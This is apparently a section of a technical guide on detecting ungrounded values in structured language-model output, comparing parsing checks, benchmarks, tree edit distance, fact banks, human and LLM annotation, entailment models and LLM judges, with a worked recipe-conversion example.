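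## Which measurements detect ungrounded content in structured output?

Software can read structured output as data, so a program can check its values one by one instead of scoring the whole text. The reference recipe step, for example, contains six values: the ingredient `potatoes` with its quantity `2` and unit `kg`, the cookware `pot`, and a timer with the quantity `20` and unit `minutes`. Four checks build on one another:

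1. Does the output parse?
2. Are all the required fields present?
3. Is each value right, meaning the same as in the reference?
4. Does each value occur in the source?

Here are the results for the six outputs. In the last column, the program looks up each quantity together with its unit.

| Output | Ungrounded content | Parses | Required fields | Values right | Values not in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
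| A (empty braces) | no | yes | all present | 6 of 6 | none |
| B (3 kg) | yes | yes | all present | 5 of 6 | 3 kg |
| C (moved phrase) | no | yes | all present | 6 of 6 | none |
| D (added salt) | yes | yes | all present | 6 of 6 | salt |
| E (missing timer) | no | yes | timer missing | 4 of 6 | none |
| F (no markup) | no | yes | all missing | 0 of 6 | none |

All six outputs parse, because a Cooklang parser accepts plain text. The check for required fields flags E and F, and the comparison with the reference flags E, F and B. D gets a full score in that comparison because it has all six reference values, and the comparison doesn't check its seventh value, the salt. Only the source check flags exactly B and D. F passes the source check because it has no values to look up, so this check is useful only alongside a check for missing fields.

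Parsing also fixes a weakness of checking the source for single words. If the source calls for 2 kg of potatoes and 20 minutes of boiling, that check can't detect an output that calls for 20 kg and 2 minutes, because each number and unit appears in the source. A parser keeps each number with its unit, so a program can search the source for "20 kg" and find that it isn't there. The program can also convert 2000 g to 2 kg before searching, which avoids a false alarm when only the unit has changed.

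These checks miss some errors. If the source has 2 kg of potatoes and 3 kg of carrots, a model can swap the amounts, and both values will still appear in the source. If D had "season with salt" without the `@`, the salt would be ordinary text, which none of these checks cover.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often valid output contains wrong values. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema (a description of the required fields) and asked for the answer in JSON. The texts were encyclopedia passages and transcripts of scanned documents and meetings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech.

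Value accuracy is the share of values in the reference that the output reproduces exactly and in the same place. The table shows the best model for each kind of text.

| Texts | Number | Best model | Valid JSON | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encyclopedia passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| scanned documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

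GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.97% of the encyclopedia passages but got every value right for only 48.6%. When Singh and colleagues forced three models to follow the schema on meetings, value accuracy changed by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

Some of the wrong values are clearly hallucinations. In one meeting, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model wrote "25 to 35". But exact matching also counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list as wrong if it is in a different order. One record that Singh and colleagues print has six values, including a sentence explaining the answer. A model that got the other five right and worded the explanation differently would score 5/6, or 83.3%, about the same as the best average for these passages. So a value accuracy of 83% doesn't mean that the model invented 17% of the values.

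The benchmark's separate faithfulness score measures word overlap with the reference, not whether the source supports the output. The false answer "25 to 35" scores 0.571 because it shares "to" and "35" with the right answer, while "United States" scores 0 against "American".

### Rewriting a table of flights

Language models can introduce errors even when passing on data that is already structured, which should be easier than extracting it from prose. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang tested a travel assistant that searches for flights and then rewrites the results for the user. Across 50 queries and three output formats, the assistant corrupted 11% to 13% of the table cells, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. There were no such errors when the software sent the search results straight to the user's screen, because the model never rewrote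 the data.

The corruption rate probably overstates how many individual values changed, because Hoang's scoring rule scores a whole table as zero if it has the wrong number of rows, even if every remaining cell is right.

A follow-up, Hoang's *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could pick out the afternoon departures from the first rows of a search result. The model got 83% of the answers completely right with 5 rows, but only 6% with 100.

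Hoang audited 99 failed answers and found that in 96 of them, every flight was real but the selection was wrong. In one conversation, the model listed 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for the afternoon flights, it listed 45, although there were only 11.

The first of these answers is an omission, and the second is a hallucination because it presents at least 34 other flights as afternoon departures. Both would pass a check that each value occurs in the source. To catch them, a program has to count the rows and repeat the selection itself.

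After Hoang corrected a prompt that had encouraged fabrication, the model invented whole flights only when the search returned no data. Testing a converter on empty input is therefore worthwhile, as is testing a speech recognizer on silence.

### Comparing outputs as trees

Another measure, tree edit distance, compares two structured outputs as trees. In JSON, an object is a node with its fields as branches and their values as leaves. The distance is the smallest number of nodes that a program must insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) uses it to detect misplaced fields, such as an address attached to the whole record instead of to a user, and scores the content separately.

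Take this ingredient again:

`{"name": "potatoes", "quantity": 2, "unit": "kg"}`

Its tree has seven nodes: the object, three field names and three values. Changing the quantity to 3 takes one renaming, or 1/7 = 0.143 of the nodes. Moving the name to the end takes two deletions and two insertions, or 4/7 = 0.571, even though field order doesn't affect the data. WER has the same problem with output C.

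*STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces STED, a semantic version of tree edit distance. It pairs fields to minimize the total difference, so their order no longer matters. It compares names and text values by meaning, treating `user_name` and `userName` as equivalent, but numbers must match exactly.

They tested it on altered versions of 75 JSON samples. A score of 1 means that two samples count as identical.

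| Change | STED | Ordinary tree edit distance, as a similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of field names replaced with equivalents | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| all field names replaced with equivalents | 0.856 | 0.759 |
| values paraphrased | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| values changed in meaning | 0.954 | 1.000 |

The ordinary distance gave the changed values a perfect score because the version tested compares only structure. STED penalizes the changed values, but less than it penalizes harmlessly renaming a tenth of the fields.

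The cut-off that Wang and colleagues suggest for separating changes of meaning from paraphrases would work poorly on their own data. The lowest score for any paraphrase was 0.918, while half of the versions with changed meanings scored about 0.961 or higher. A cut-off that accepts every paraphrase would therefore also accept at least half of those with changed meanings.

STED is designed to measure how consistent a model's repeated answers are, not whether they are true. A model that writes 3 kg every time is perfectly consistent, even if the amount is wrong. According to *Object Aligner* (2026), which describes a competing tool, STED also returns only a single number and has no settings for individual fields. Such settings would be useful for recipes, where a developer might accept "saucepan" for "pot" but no change to an amount.

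### Checking numbers against a bank of facts

Some correct numbers don't appear in the source because the model has to calculate them. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) handles this with a fact bank of recorded values and the results of calculations on them. A program then extracts every number from the output and looks for a fact that supports it.

The models wrote short texts about 280 nights of sleep data from 20 people. One text gave a person's sleep as 5 hours 47 minutes and described this as 1 hour 38 minutes below average. The average in the fact bank was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the difference should have been 1 hour 9 minutes.

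Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of producing the texts. In the first, ordinary code did the calculations and chose what to report, and the model only put the results into words. In the other two, the model did everything in response to a single prompt. The ranges cover six models.

| Method | Invalid output | Wrong or unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| code calculates, model writes | 0% | 0.3–2.0% |
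| single prompt with examples | 0% | 3.4–38.9% |
| single prompt without examples | 0–32.5% | 11.0–54.2% |

When the prompt included examples, every output had a valid format, but almost two in five numbers from one model were wrong or unsupported, which a format check would not have detected.

The error rate covers only numbers and leaves out texts that contain none. Cheng and colleagues count unsupported causes separately, for instance when a text mentions late caffeine without a record of it. GPT-4o mini made this kind of error in 42.2% of its texts when the prompt had no examples.

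A fact bank is easy to build from sleep data, which is already in numbers. For a recipe, a program first has to extract the amounts from prose, and any mistake it makes becomes a false entry in the bank. Someone should check the bank by hand, at least for a sample of recipes.

### Marking errors in free text

Some fields contain whole sentences, such as the findings in a radiology report. In these fields, annotators can mark and categorize each passage that the source doesn't support. This method, called error-span annotation, needs no reference text.

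In *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had people compare short texts written by language models with the data the texts were based on. Two of their categories, "incorrect" and "not checkable", closely match contradiction and addition. In their example, the data list a phone's display as 320x240 pixels and don't include where the phone is made. The claim that the display is 320x320 is incorrect, and the claim that the phone comes from Finland is not checkable.

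Annotators often disagree about exactly which words are wrong. When two people marked the same 100 texts, their labels for individual words had a correlation of only 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 for the number of errors in each text and 0.85 for the number in each subject area, such as weather or sport. Such annotation is therefore better for estimating an error rate than for locating every error.

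Human annotation is also fairly cheap if the texts are short and don't require expertise, though clinicians would cost far more. Kasner and Dušek paid £9 an hour, and the median time for 20 texts was 47 minutes, or about 35 pence per text.

Language models can mark errors in text at a lower cost than human annotators. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found moderate agreement between models and people across three tasks. Without detailed instructions, Llama 3.3's overlap with expert annotations fell from an F1 score of 0.20 to 0.11. In a talk, *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, Dušek (2026) reported that models tended to nitpick and that about half of the errors they marked were real, as were about half of those marked by people.

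Results for translation are less favorable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other significantly more than models agreed with them. A developer who wants to replace people with a model should first compare the two on the texts in question.

### Entailment models

Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, which closely matches the definition of faithfulness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an output that the source doesn't entail. In the paper's example, if the source describes the weather as cold and wet, an output that calls it cold and windy is a hallucination, but one that mentions only the cold is merely incomplete.

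In one test, several models had to identify which of two versions of a source sentence contained a hallucination. On English paraphrases, a small entailment model had an F1 score of 0.90. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 over six differently worded prompts, with scores from 0.69 to 0.94. Llama 3 8B averaged only 0.51, about what guessing would give. On translations, one of the larger language models beat the entailment model in every direction except French to English.

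The test was easier than real checking, because the models were told that exactly one of the two versions was wrong. Gogoulou and colleagues also used only 119 English test examples. But many of the errors were changed numbers, names and negations, which word overlap measures poorly.

A program can turn each field of structured output into a sentence for an entailment model to check. Output B would become "the recipe uses 3 kg of potatoes", which the source doesn't imply. The model can take D's "season with salt" unchanged, with or without markup.

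### LLM judges

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* is a broader comparison of methods for detecting hallucination, covering 37 models and four datasets of dialogue and question answering. It compares the metrics with labelled hallucinations on only two of the datasets, using existing responses. The 37 models wrote answers for the other two, where the study compares the metrics with each other but not with human judgments.

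The table gives weighted F1 scores, where 1 means a method reproduced every label. The classifier was trained on dialogue data. The question-based method generates questions from a response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The similarity score is the BERTScore between the response and the source, and the last column gives scores for several methods combined.

| Responses | LLM judge | Trained classifier | Question-based method | Similarity to source | Combination |
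|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film conversations (CMU) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TopicalChat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The LLM judge had the best average and was the only method without a very poor result. The judge was the smaller GPT-4o mini, although the paper calls it GPT-4. GPT-4o mini also agreed fairly well with the human raters in Janiak and colleagues' study.

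The first two rows make several methods look better than they are. More than 80% of the responses in those rows were hallucinated, so a program that labels everything a hallucination scores about 0.75. The similarity score and the combination labeled nearly every response a hallucination. The judge clearly beat the 0.75 baseline on the film conversations but scored slightly below it on TopicalChat.

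The study also calculated ROUGE-L for the new answers but left it out of the comparison with the labels. It therefore supports using an LLM judge but doesn't show how much better a judge is than ROUGE-L.

Judges also make mistakes, including missing wrong numbers. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers planted 74 number errors in answers. One evaluator's scores reflected 17 of them, and its written explanations mentioned another 7, which left 50 undetected. Newer models probably do better, and a developer can easily test a judge by changing amounts in correct recipes and counting how many of the changes it catches.

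A judge's overall score may also depend little on the errors it lists. In an experiment described in Dušek's talk, researchers deleted errors from a judge's list and then had the judge give a new score. Only 18% of the scores changed, and some of those got worse. It's safer to count the listed errors and ignore the overall score.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's ratings. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) had three models rate the importance of corrections under different prompts. The rank correlation between the ratings averaged no more than 0.68 and was negative in extreme cases. The models took about 5 to 7 seconds per sentence, while the paper's own method took 0.44 seconds. At the models' speed, judging 10,000 recipe steps one after another would take between 13 and 20 hours.

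### How to report the results

A team that converts text can combine these measurements at a reasonable cost:

1. Keep WER or ROUGE-L for regression testing, to see whether a new prompt or model has changed the output, and publish the settings.
2. Report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, since a lower total can hide a rise in added words.
3. Check the values. Report how many outputs parse, how many required values are missing, how many differ from the reference and how many have no support in the source. Use an entailment model or a tested judge for free text.
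4. Have people label a sample of outputs against the source, and use the labels to estimate how well each score predicts hallucination.

For the last step, the sample should include outputs that passed every automatic check. Otherwise nobody will find out what the checks miss.

Suppose a team converts 1,000 recipes, and its source check flags 80 of them. People label all 80, along with a random 200 of the 920 that passed. Each of those 200 therefore represents 920/200 = 4.6 recipes. The team also wants to know whether a WER above 0.3 is a useful warning sign.

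| Source check | WER | Recipes | Labelled | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | above 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15.0 |
| flagged | 0.3 or less | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45.0 |
| passed | above 0.3 | 184 | 40 | 1 | 4.6 |
| passed | 0.3 or less | 736 | 160 | 3 | 13.8 |
| all | | 1,000 | 280 | 64 | 78.4 |

About 7.8% of the recipes contain a hallucination. The precision and recall of the two warning signs are:

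| Warning sign | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| flagged by the source check | 60/80 = 75% | 60/78.4 = 77% |
| WER above 0.3 | 19.6/204 = 9.6% | 19.6/78.4 = 25% |

In this invented case, a high WER is almost useless as a warning, because 9.6% of recipes with a high WER contain a hallucination, compared with 7.8% of all recipes. Real data could give a better or worse result, which is the reason to measure it.

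The recall figures are uncertain because they depend heavily on four hallucinations found among the 200 recipes that passed. The 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate among recipes that passed is about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the source check's recall could be between 56% and 89%. Labelling more of these recipes would narrow the range. At the rate Kasner and Dušek paid, the 280 labels would cost about £100, or twice that if two people read every recipe.
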